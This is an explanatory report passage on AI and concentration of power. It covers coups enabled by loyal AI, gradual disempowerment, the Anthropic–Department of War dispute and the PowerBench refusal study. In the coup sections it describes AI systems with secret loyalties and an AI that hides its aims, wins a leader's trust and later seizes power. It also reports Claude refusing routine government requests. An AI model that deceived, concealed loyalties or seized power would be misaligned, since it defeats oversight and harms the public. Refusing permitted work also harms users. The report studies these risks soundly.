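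METR saw no significant bottleneck ahead, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff also disagreed about the conclusions, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The best current estimate is a doubling of speed at one company, and a self-sustaining loop remains unproven.

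### How closely rivals follow

The leading developers' public models have similar ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Elo ratings, which are calculated from people's votes between pairs of AI answers. In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another. By the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, the lowest-rated of the four, only 53% of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was 79 points behind Anthropic and would win about 39% of votes against it. With gaps this small, an ordinary new release could change which developer ranks first.

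Open-weight models also limit what a leader can do. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and nobody can take the copies back. The best closed model's lead over the best open one is still small, but it grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI.

Votes on answers, though, are a poor measure of how well a model does research, and they cover only public models. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR reported on them. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The internal models make that argument untenable. A developer that keeps its best models for its own research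 could therefore build a lead before its competitors or government knew about it.

### When safety is a reason to keep AI in few hands

Developers can have good reasons to withhold a model. Anthropic did not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public, and OpenAI restricts who may use the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. A model that finds weaknesses in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. If a few trusted organisations get it first, they can make repairs before attackers have the same tool. But those organisations, chosen by a private company, then have a capability that everyone else lacks.

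The harm from such a delay depends on how fast AI is improving. At today's pace, withholding a model for four months leaves others with moderately worse tools. If capability doubled every month, the same delay would leave them with tools one-sixteenth as capable, and the developer would have far more power over anyone waiting for access.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redaction of research methods from METR's report. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His safety argument is reasonable, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so we cannot tell from the decision alone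 how much each motive contributed.

Independent evaluators can ease this conflict, because they can warn the public without publishing the methods. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence. However, Anthropic had invited METR and decided what to remove. An evaluator would be a stronger check if a developer could not refuse it access.

IFP, an American think tank, proposes a way to slow dangerous research without preserving the leader's advantage. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, developers would have incentives to move computing power and staff into safety work or into spreading existing AI capabilities. Using chips to serve customers instead of training the next model would slow the leader and help others catch up. This works less well for a tool such as an expert hacking system, because the danger comes from spreading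 it.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world

A lead in AI could also become a lead in economic output. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and declares American dominance in AI a goal of the Trump administration. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether such a divergence could leave the leading country with almost all of the world's output without it attacking anyone. Its author calls the analysis speculative.

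If all countries grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes never change. Forethought's argument therefore requires growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. This could happen under full automation, because a country could spend its output on more machines and AI systems, which would do more work and produce more output to spend. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

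where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while the rest of the world, acting as a single economy, starts with 40% and grows at 4%. The country's share reaches 69% after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 98% after sixteen and a half. Shortly afterwards the formula gives infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth down.

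A country with a quarter of world output would fall behind if the other three quarters traded freely with one another and grew as a single economy. To stay ahead, the leader needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. Forethought considers this attainable for the United States. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain relative to the rest of the world would give the United States about 70%. But Britain started from a much smaller share, so an eightfold increase was easier. A coalition is more realistic, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

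No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips are the hardest to make alone. To do so, the United States would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chip manufacturers depend on. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third, so a country with 60% of world output would keep its 60% share. But the losses might well be unequal. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's only to half, the leader's share would drop to 50% and it would no longer have an advantage. Other countries could therefore use chip machinery as leverage, at least until the leader learned to build its own. Forethought thinks the leader would more likely reduce its dependence gradually, or negotiate trade on terms that preserved its lead, since it would do relatively well without a deal.

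Forethought's strongest objection is that followers can copy. Imitating a technology is easier than discovering it, which helped Japan and later China grow faster than the United States. DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. The leader's own companies would also want to sell abroad. American AI systems might teach German workers to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, and it could not easily keep foreigners from taking apart products they had already bought. The White House instead wants to achieve dominance by exporting technology, which would spread it further.

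A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems did the research, because no human employees would know the important secrets and foreign governments would have nobody to recruit as a spy. Even a small country might then outgrow the rest if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months. This argument is persuasive for research methods but less so for robots and factories, which other countries could still inspect. If software progress stalled while countries still needed years to build up their industries, those behind could obtain equally good AI and catch up before the leader's advantage became permanent.

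Energy could also slow the leader. Cunningham and colleagues list electricity among the possible limits on computing power, and report that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Forethought considers energy mainly as something a leader could capture. Only about a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth, and a country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the rest could make that lead permanent.

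Forethought deliberately leaves out military retaliation, and the LessWrong commenter assumes there will be no attack or strong trade embargo. These are large omissions, because countries that expected to become permanently powerless would have strong reasons to act while they still could, by withholding materials, sabotaging data centres or going to war. The coalition might also split, since any majority of its members could later outgrow the rest in the same way. Forethought thinks that a common ideology could prevent this, and that a single country would have a government to hold it together.

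The essay concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its author is unsure whether any country would make that effort. The most likely route is an American-led coalition that extends today's export controls on AI chips to exclude authoritarian states. That would concentrate power in a group of governments that could still restrain one another, rather than in a single controller.

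A company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would start with far less. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's machines could double their own number every month, it would own $512 trillion after nine months. If doubling took a year, which was Forethought's original estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would own only $1.7 trillion by then. Forethought now considers faster doubling more plausible, but still thinks a company is unlikely to succeed, because it would have to keep its monopoly throughout and its government would have strong security reasons to intervene.

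## Seizing power with AI in place of people

Someone who already runs a government, an army or a leading AI company could take control of a country without outgrowing anyone, by staging a coup, an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI would make coups much easier, even in established democracies, because plotters would need far fewer people. The argument concerns AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No system can do all of this yet. Forethought reported in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

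### Why a coup needs many people

The political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect others to do. Most officers want to avoid joining the losing side or fighting their comrades, so their politics may matter less than their guess about who will win. This is why plotters often seize a broadcasting station early and announce that they have already succeeded.

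Suppose a battalion commander values being on the winning side at 10, whichever side that is, and keeping his oath at 4. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining is worth 10p to him and staying loyal is worth 10(1 − p) + 4, so he joins only if p is above 70%. When every commander reasons like this and expects the others to stay loyal, p is low and nobody joins. Forethought similarly attributes the rarity of coups in mature democracies to soldiers being loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to be loyal too. Obedient autonomous weapons would follow the plotters' orders whatever the coup's chance of success.

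The number of people matters as well. Suppose a coup fails if even one of the people it needs refuses, and each of them refuses independently with probability 1%. The chance that all n people comply is then 0.99^n:

| People needed | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

If AI systems that always obeyed took over 450 of 500 posts, the plotters' chance of success would rise from under 1% to 61%, even though 50 people could still refuse.

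In practice, soldiers in the same unit tend to obey or refuse together, because they hear the same rumours, fear the same punishments and watch one another. Suppose that in nine situations out of ten nobody would refuse, and that in the tenth each person refuses with probability 10%. The average refusal rate is still 1%, but all 500 people now comply 90% of the time. Plotters can also choose people they expect to obey, and they do not need the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could stop other forces from intervening. Human refusal is therefore a weaker protection than the table suggests, although Forethought still says it has been a crucial check on power throughout history.

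Copies of a single AI model would be even more alike than soldiers. If 500 copies always made the same decision, and the model had a 1% chance of refusing a particular illegal order, there would be a 99% chance that all of them would obey. But if its developer had reliably trained the model to refuse such orders, every copy would refuse, and plotters could not find a few willing ones. Protection would therefore depend mostly on who decides how the model behaves, rather than on how many copies could refuse.

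### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

The first of Forethought's three risk factors is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader. Such a workforce could be introduced without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey him. The robots' developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. As a result, the robots will carry out his illegal orders in some circumstances.

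Specifying the right behaviour would be hard even without a crisis. A commander-in-chief has legitimate authority, and an army could not function if its weapons questioned every order. In a constitutional dispute, the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal, and a drone may have too little information to judge. Today's military AI systems follow instructions and leave legal questions to human operators. Forethought wants fully autonomous systems to refuse some orders even when a leader insists the orders are legal, but acknowledges that people may be reluctant to trust AI with such decisions.

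Loyal AI could also help a leader who has no robot army. Within a civil service, it could expand surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents until an elected leader could no longer be removed. After a coup, it could do the work of people who went on strike. The new ruler could eventually replace the supporters who made the coup possible with AI, and would then depend on nobody. A separate danger is that citizens might slowly lose their influence without anyone seizing power.

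Hidden loyalties are the second risk factor. An AI system could appear to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading developer, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. Experiments have shown that models can hide their goals, but Forethought describes the deception in today's systems as basic and easy to discover. It judged in 2025 that giving a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would be very difficult.

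Automated AI research could make a secret loyalty easier to hide, because fewer employees would see how a company builds its models. Detection methods should improve too, but auditors may have weaker AI than the developer, or may lack access to the training data and the model's internals. An army's inspection could also come too late if the AI that helped build the system was already compromised. This is the most speculative of the three risk factors, since the loyalty would have to survive every inspection until armies or governments had come to rely on the system.

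The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI, which would be dangerous even if the army had no autonomous weapons. A small group could use such AI to develop weapons quickly and in secret, or to improve the strategy and propaganda of a conventional coup. If the army did have autonomous weapons, the group might hack them. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. A few people could then control more skilled labour than any government employs.

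Access to the best AI models could narrow in two ways. Rising costs, self-improving AI or a government decision to merge all development into one project might reduce the number of developers. Within each developer, AI might replace the researchers who now need access, and a chief executive or senior official could demand access without monitoring. Ordinary staff at Anthropic, not just executives, already use unreleased models that are better than those the public has.

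Forethought combines all three factors in a scenario set in 2030. The US government merges AI development into one project, and the project's director replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. These systems make later ones secretly loyal to him, including those the army uses. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House.

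The story is useful mainly for showing how many safeguards must fail. The director needs a project without close competitors, a workforce in which no human can object, auditors who find nothing, and an army that buys critical systems from a single source. Any one safeguard might stop him if it held, but losing one makes the others easier to lose, because a project without rivals would also have the best tools for deceiving its auditors.

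### Whether rivals, distrust or new rules would prevent it

Forethought accepts that a small group with advanced AI would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone else had access to the same capabilities, because different actors could keep one another in check. This is a good reason to doubt that such a coup could happen soon, while the leading developers have similar capabilities, but it becomes weaker if faster progress widens the gap between them. Defenders would also need AI that could act where the coup was happening, since a rival company's excellent model would be little help against robots that had already surrounded a parliament.

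A leader might also hesitate to rely on AI to seize power, because the system could fail, serve its developer, or pursue goals of its own. Forethought agrees that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously untrustworthy. But an AI system that concealed its aims could gain the leader's trust, help the coup succeed, and later seize power itself. Human accomplices might betray him too, so he only has to believe that AI is less likely to do so than his generals are.

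Institutions may adapt before any of this becomes possible. Armies already understand that sound command structures matter and have their own reasons to test weapons carefully. Forethought proposes that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. It also proposes that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and share information about the models' capabilities. Other proposals would require several parties to approve important actions, or make AI systems follow the law.

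Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to a coup. But it argues that some, such as oversight by another branch of government, are outside any one person's control. It adds that leaders may never consider seizing power unless they see a clear opportunity, so safeguards could prevent an attempt instead of having to defeat one. This is persuasive for rules adopted early, but once a president commands a large autonomous force, enforcing a law against using it for a coup would depend on that same force.

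Warnings about AI-enabled coups could also make them more likely. A general who hears that the first person to control autonomous forces might rule indefinitely has a new reason to want that control, if only to stop a rival from getting it. Forethought hopes the warnings will instead lead powerful people to support protections against all of them, because none of them knows who would win. Someone who already expects to win has less reason to support such protections, so governments would do better to agree on safeguards while the outcome is still uncertain. If rivals could verify that everyone was following the rules, they would also have less fear pushing them to move first.

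### What current models refuse

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave, says they should not help concentrate power illegitimately. OpenAI's published rules oppose eroding civic participation. Such rules could restore some of the protection that human refusal gives today, but only if the model recognises that a request is illegitimate. Someone planning a coup is unlikely to say so, and may split the work into requests that look like ordinary administration. Developers can also change their rules, and Forethought notes that some employees use internal models with few safety restrictions.

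*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested how often models refuse to help people gain power. It used 576 requests of three types. In self-empowerment, the user gains power without taking it from anyone. In disempowerment, someone else loses power and the user gains none. In power grabbing, the user takes power from another party, for instance by winning a promotion that displaces their boss. Another 192 requests shifted no power but included content that models tend to refuse for other reasons.

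The researchers sent each request once to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. A separate AI model judged the answers and counted one as a refusal only if nothing significant in it advanced the user's goal.

| Type of request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Self-empowerment | 3.1% |
| Disempowerment | 14.5% |
| Power grabbing | 23.6% |
| No power shifted | 20.3% |

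All 24 models refused power grabbing most often of the three power-shifting types, and self-empowerment least often. They also refused power grabbing more often than the sum of their refusal rates for the other two types. Models refused 13.8% of power grabs when an individual lost power and 41.3% when a whole society did. This suggests that models respond to something about taking power, especially on a large scale.

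But models still gave some help with about 59% of the requests to take power from a society. On average, the most compliant model refused about 1% of power-shifting requests and the least compliant refused 35%, so a user turned away by one model could try another. Users who already dominated others met little extra resistance. Martorell and colleagues found no clear effect of existing power within any single type of request, and only a modest effect when they combined the types. A safeguard against extreme concentration of power ought to be stricter with people who are already powerful.

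When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds of refusal roughly doubled for requests that shifted power and rose by less for other requests. That might help in an organisation where AI systems give one another orders, but a human plotter could avoid it by giving the orders personally. Models also helped users from other countries take power from Americans slightly more often than the reverse. Swapping users and targets between the American and Chinese sides changed refusal rates by less than two percentage points, so this difference matters mainly because so many people use the models.

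PowerBench measures the advice a model gives in a single exchange, which is very different from controlling an army. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, and their requests mentioned no illegal or violent methods, so a model might refuse to help with a real plot more often than these figures suggest. It might also help more often if a plotter spread the request over several conversations. Not every refusal is desirable, since people in a free society compete for promotions, licences and votes. The automated judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of the 60 answers they checked, which is good enough to compare types of request, but the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

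### Anthropic's refusal of the Department of War

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, tested whether an AI supplier can refuse a government. The dispute was about who decides how an army may use AI, not about a coup.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic kept those two prohibitions but dropped most of its other restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's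 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

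Secretary of War Pete Hegseth replied that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. The department also had a practical concern. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. An officer in the middle of an operation might not have time to negotiate with a supplier.

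On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic responded that no amount of intimidation or punishment would change its position, and that it would challenge any supply chain risk designation in court.

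Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two different laws, which led to two court cases. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March while the case continued, and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process beforehand. The law in that case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. She also noted that the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in writing that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The department could still choose another supplier under the ruling.

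The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it declined to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1.

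Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains why the courts reached opposite results. The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic lacked bad motives, but held that this law does not require them. It was enough that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation and that lives could be lost. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malicious intent as well.

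The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. In one, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing showed the agency was dissatisfied. The appeals court treated the refusals as evidence of what might happen in a military operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also considered it sufficient that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory supply altered updates. That reasoning could apply to any company that supplies AI models, although the court also relied on Anthropic's own conduct.

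On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court overturns the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its supply chain.

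Anthropic was therefore able to refuse, and it kept some leverage because the government wanted its product. In April, while the dispute continued, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. But refusal by one supplier is much weaker than refusal by soldiers, because a coup may need hundreds of people to comply, while a government needs only one capable supplier. If four suppliers each had an independent 90% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only 66% of the time. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Buying from several companies, which Forethought recommends as a protection against hidden loyalties, also makes any one company's refusal easier to ignore.

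Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contracts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see the department's prompts, alter a deployed model or switch it off. This finding undermined the government's claim that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. It also means Anthropic could not have stopped the department from breaking the agreement, and might never have learned of a breach.

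Officials did little to slow the president's order. Eight civilian agencies ordered an end to their use of Anthropic's products, most of them within hours, and Lin later found those orders unlawful. This suggests that officials may all comply with an order that looks routine, even if a court later finds it illegal. It is weak evidence of how soldiers would behave in a coup, because an order to cancel software is much easier to obey than an order to fire on a crowd.

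A model trained to refuse illegal orders might resist where officials did not. But the appeals court accepted that the risk of Claude refusing to cooperate was a reason to exclude its developer. If that ruling stands, a company that builds this safeguard into a military system could lose the contract to a competitor that doesn't.

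## How citizens could lose leverage without a coup

Citizens could also lose their influence without anyone giving an illegal order. Companies and governments might replace people with AI one job at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost, until the powerful no longer needed most of the population. Elections, courts and newspapers could survive the change but might restrain the powerful less than they do now.

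### Why institutions respond to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to fail if they neglect the people who supply them. This dependence is hard to notice because every society has had it.

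In the economy, consumers account for about 70% of American spending, and they get most of their money by working. In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited the harm ideologies can do. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even if it ruined every human who believed it. In government, even a dictatorship needs people to staff its secret police.

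These ties could weaken even if every AI system did what it was told. A company that keeps people in charge of purchasing may lose business to one whose AI buys faster, and a government that fears its neighbours has a similar reason to automate its army. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy or food. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because output and living standards might still be rising.

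The state could make up for falling wages by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only shifts the burden, because the government could then withhold the payments people live on. Imas has the same worry about a basic income. Universal basic capital would reduce the danger, especially if a constitution protected it.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because ordinary people bring them money and can threaten their hold on power. Governments build schools and run honest courts partly because educated workers in a well-run country pay more tax. A government that lived on revenue from AI would lose that reason to do so.

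Drago and Laine compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its citizens. Many rentier states suffer from a "resource curse", in which natural wealth leaves most people poorer or less free. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, since it could replace soldiers and officials as well as taxpayers, and will not run out.

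Drago and Laine think citizens could lose leverage even if customers' preference for humans preserves some jobs. Parents may always prefer human teachers, for example, but the state would have less reason to pay for schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

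### One budget at three stages

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, the government collects €100 billion a year, mostly from workers. As automation spreads, the economy grows and five AI firms come to pay most of the tax.

| | Today | Partial automation | Near-full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages and workers' spending | €70bn | €45bn | €10bn |
| Taxes on five AI firms | €2bn | €55bn | €170bn |
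| Other revenue | €28bn | €30bn | €20bn |
| Total | €100bn | €130bn | €200bn |
| Annual revenue lost if all workers strike for a month | 5.8% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Annual revenue lost if one AI firm leaves | 0.4% | 8.5% | 17% |

Today, citizens can withhold work, taxes, military service, votes and obedience. A general strike would cost the treasury 5.8% of its annual revenue and stop trains, hospitals and the tax office. The government also has a financial reason to educate people. If a training programme costs €1 billion a year and raises tax revenue from workers by 2%, it brings in €1.4 billion.

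Under partial automation, the same programme brings in €0.9 billion, so a finance minister who considered only revenue would cancel it. Most workers have lost bargaining power, but any human technicians the AI firms still need have gained it. They could interrupt 42% of the state's revenue by striking, although they might use this power only to raise their own pay. Everyone can still vote, and many soldiers and officials are still people who can refuse orders.

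Under near-full automation, the programme brings in €0.2 billion, and a general strike hardly affects the budget. If the government pays everyone €12,000 a year, the average person receives twelve times what they pay in taxes on wages and spending. Citizens can still vote, protest or disobey, but the state may need few people to help it keep order.

The government still depends on AI firms, however. A single firm could threaten to leave and take 17% of the government's revenue with it, more than three times what all workers pay combined. The state would care less about workers, as Drago and Laine argue, but it would also have strong reasons to please the firms' owners. Citizens' main remaining leverage would then be their votes.

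### Elections that decide little

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, does not expect a country such as the United States to take away the vote. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she described how elections could continue but decide little. Small groups within parties would choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies, and these systems would favour candidates who approved of the companies. With hardly any jobs left, candidates would compete by offering larger state payments. Voters would accept the arrangement because they were getting richer, while a few oligarchs decided foreign policy and investment and shaped what people believed.

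This scenario requires more than the loss of wages. A new party could win votes by campaigning against the companies, unless biased systems kept its candidates off the ballot or its message away from voters. Hadshar also thinks that AI tools might help the majority coordinate better than it ever has, and says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration if AI stopped improving at its current level. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under human-level AI as a tail risk, an unlikely but severe outcome.

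If it did happen, it could be hard to reverse. Hadshar points out that Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and that the Soviet Union had to compete with countries that were run differently. A single dominant power would have no such rivals. Several powers might instead use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world's resources, though she is unsure whether this will be technically possible.

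### What oil states show

Oil offers a partial test of these arguments, because it gives governments money that few citizens help produce. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. He found at least limited support for three explanations: oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and buy support, it pays for larger security forces, and growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. The first two would apply just as well to revenue from AI.

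Oil countries may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), with some data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources, and many of their tests even suggested a "resource blessing".

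*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 the other countries did so more than twice as often as the oil producers.

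Researchers still disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find that oil has no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. Research by Thad Dunning, cited in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise. Oil has probably helped some dictators stay in power since the 1970s, but it does not have the same effect everywhere.

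Andersen and Ross's explanation also suggests that AI would free a government from relying on its citizens only if the government could tax the AI firms. If the firms kept their profits, as foreign oil companies once did, the government would be short of money, and the firms' owners would gain most of the power.

Norway is the usual counterexample. Its government expects a net cash flow of 686 billion kroner from petroleum in 2026 (*Revised national budget 2026*, 2026), and the country's wealth fund holds $2.2 trillion (Thorsson, *Norway raises oil, gas revenue forecast to $78 billion for 2026*, 2026). Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it discovered oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

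This is encouraging for today's democracies, but Norway still depends on its workers. Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus* reports that non-petroleum taxes came to just over 40% of the mainland economy's output in 2025. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can handle a large extra income, but much weaker evidence about how a democracy would fare if it collected almost nothing from wages.

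Rulers of oil states may also share oil money because they fear revolt. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in most Gulf monarchies, and especially in Oman, to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine, who cite them in *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that such threats would work against a state with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

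The comparison with oil fails if AI replaces the people that every oil state still needs, such as soldiers, officials and the workers who maintain the wells. No existing country governs without such people, so there is no example of how a government would behave without them. Unlike oil fields, AI firms can also move abroad, so governments might have less control over their main source of income.

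### AI advice and persuasion

Citizens can use their remaining leverage only if they understand what is happening and agree on what to do about it. Hadshar is particularly concerned about journalists and judges, who may need AI to keep up with the flow of information. She worries more about systems that are useful enough to rely on but subtly biased than about systems that give obviously bad advice, which people would stop using.

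*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI can change people's minds, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

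The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
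| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI still had a 4.1-point advantage after 43 of the debaters had spent about eight hours studying and practising against it. Its advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

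The total number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants largely could not tell which claims were false. Personal data may matter less than expected. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises earlier work in which facts persuaded people more than personalisation did, although other researchers have found that tailored messages work better.

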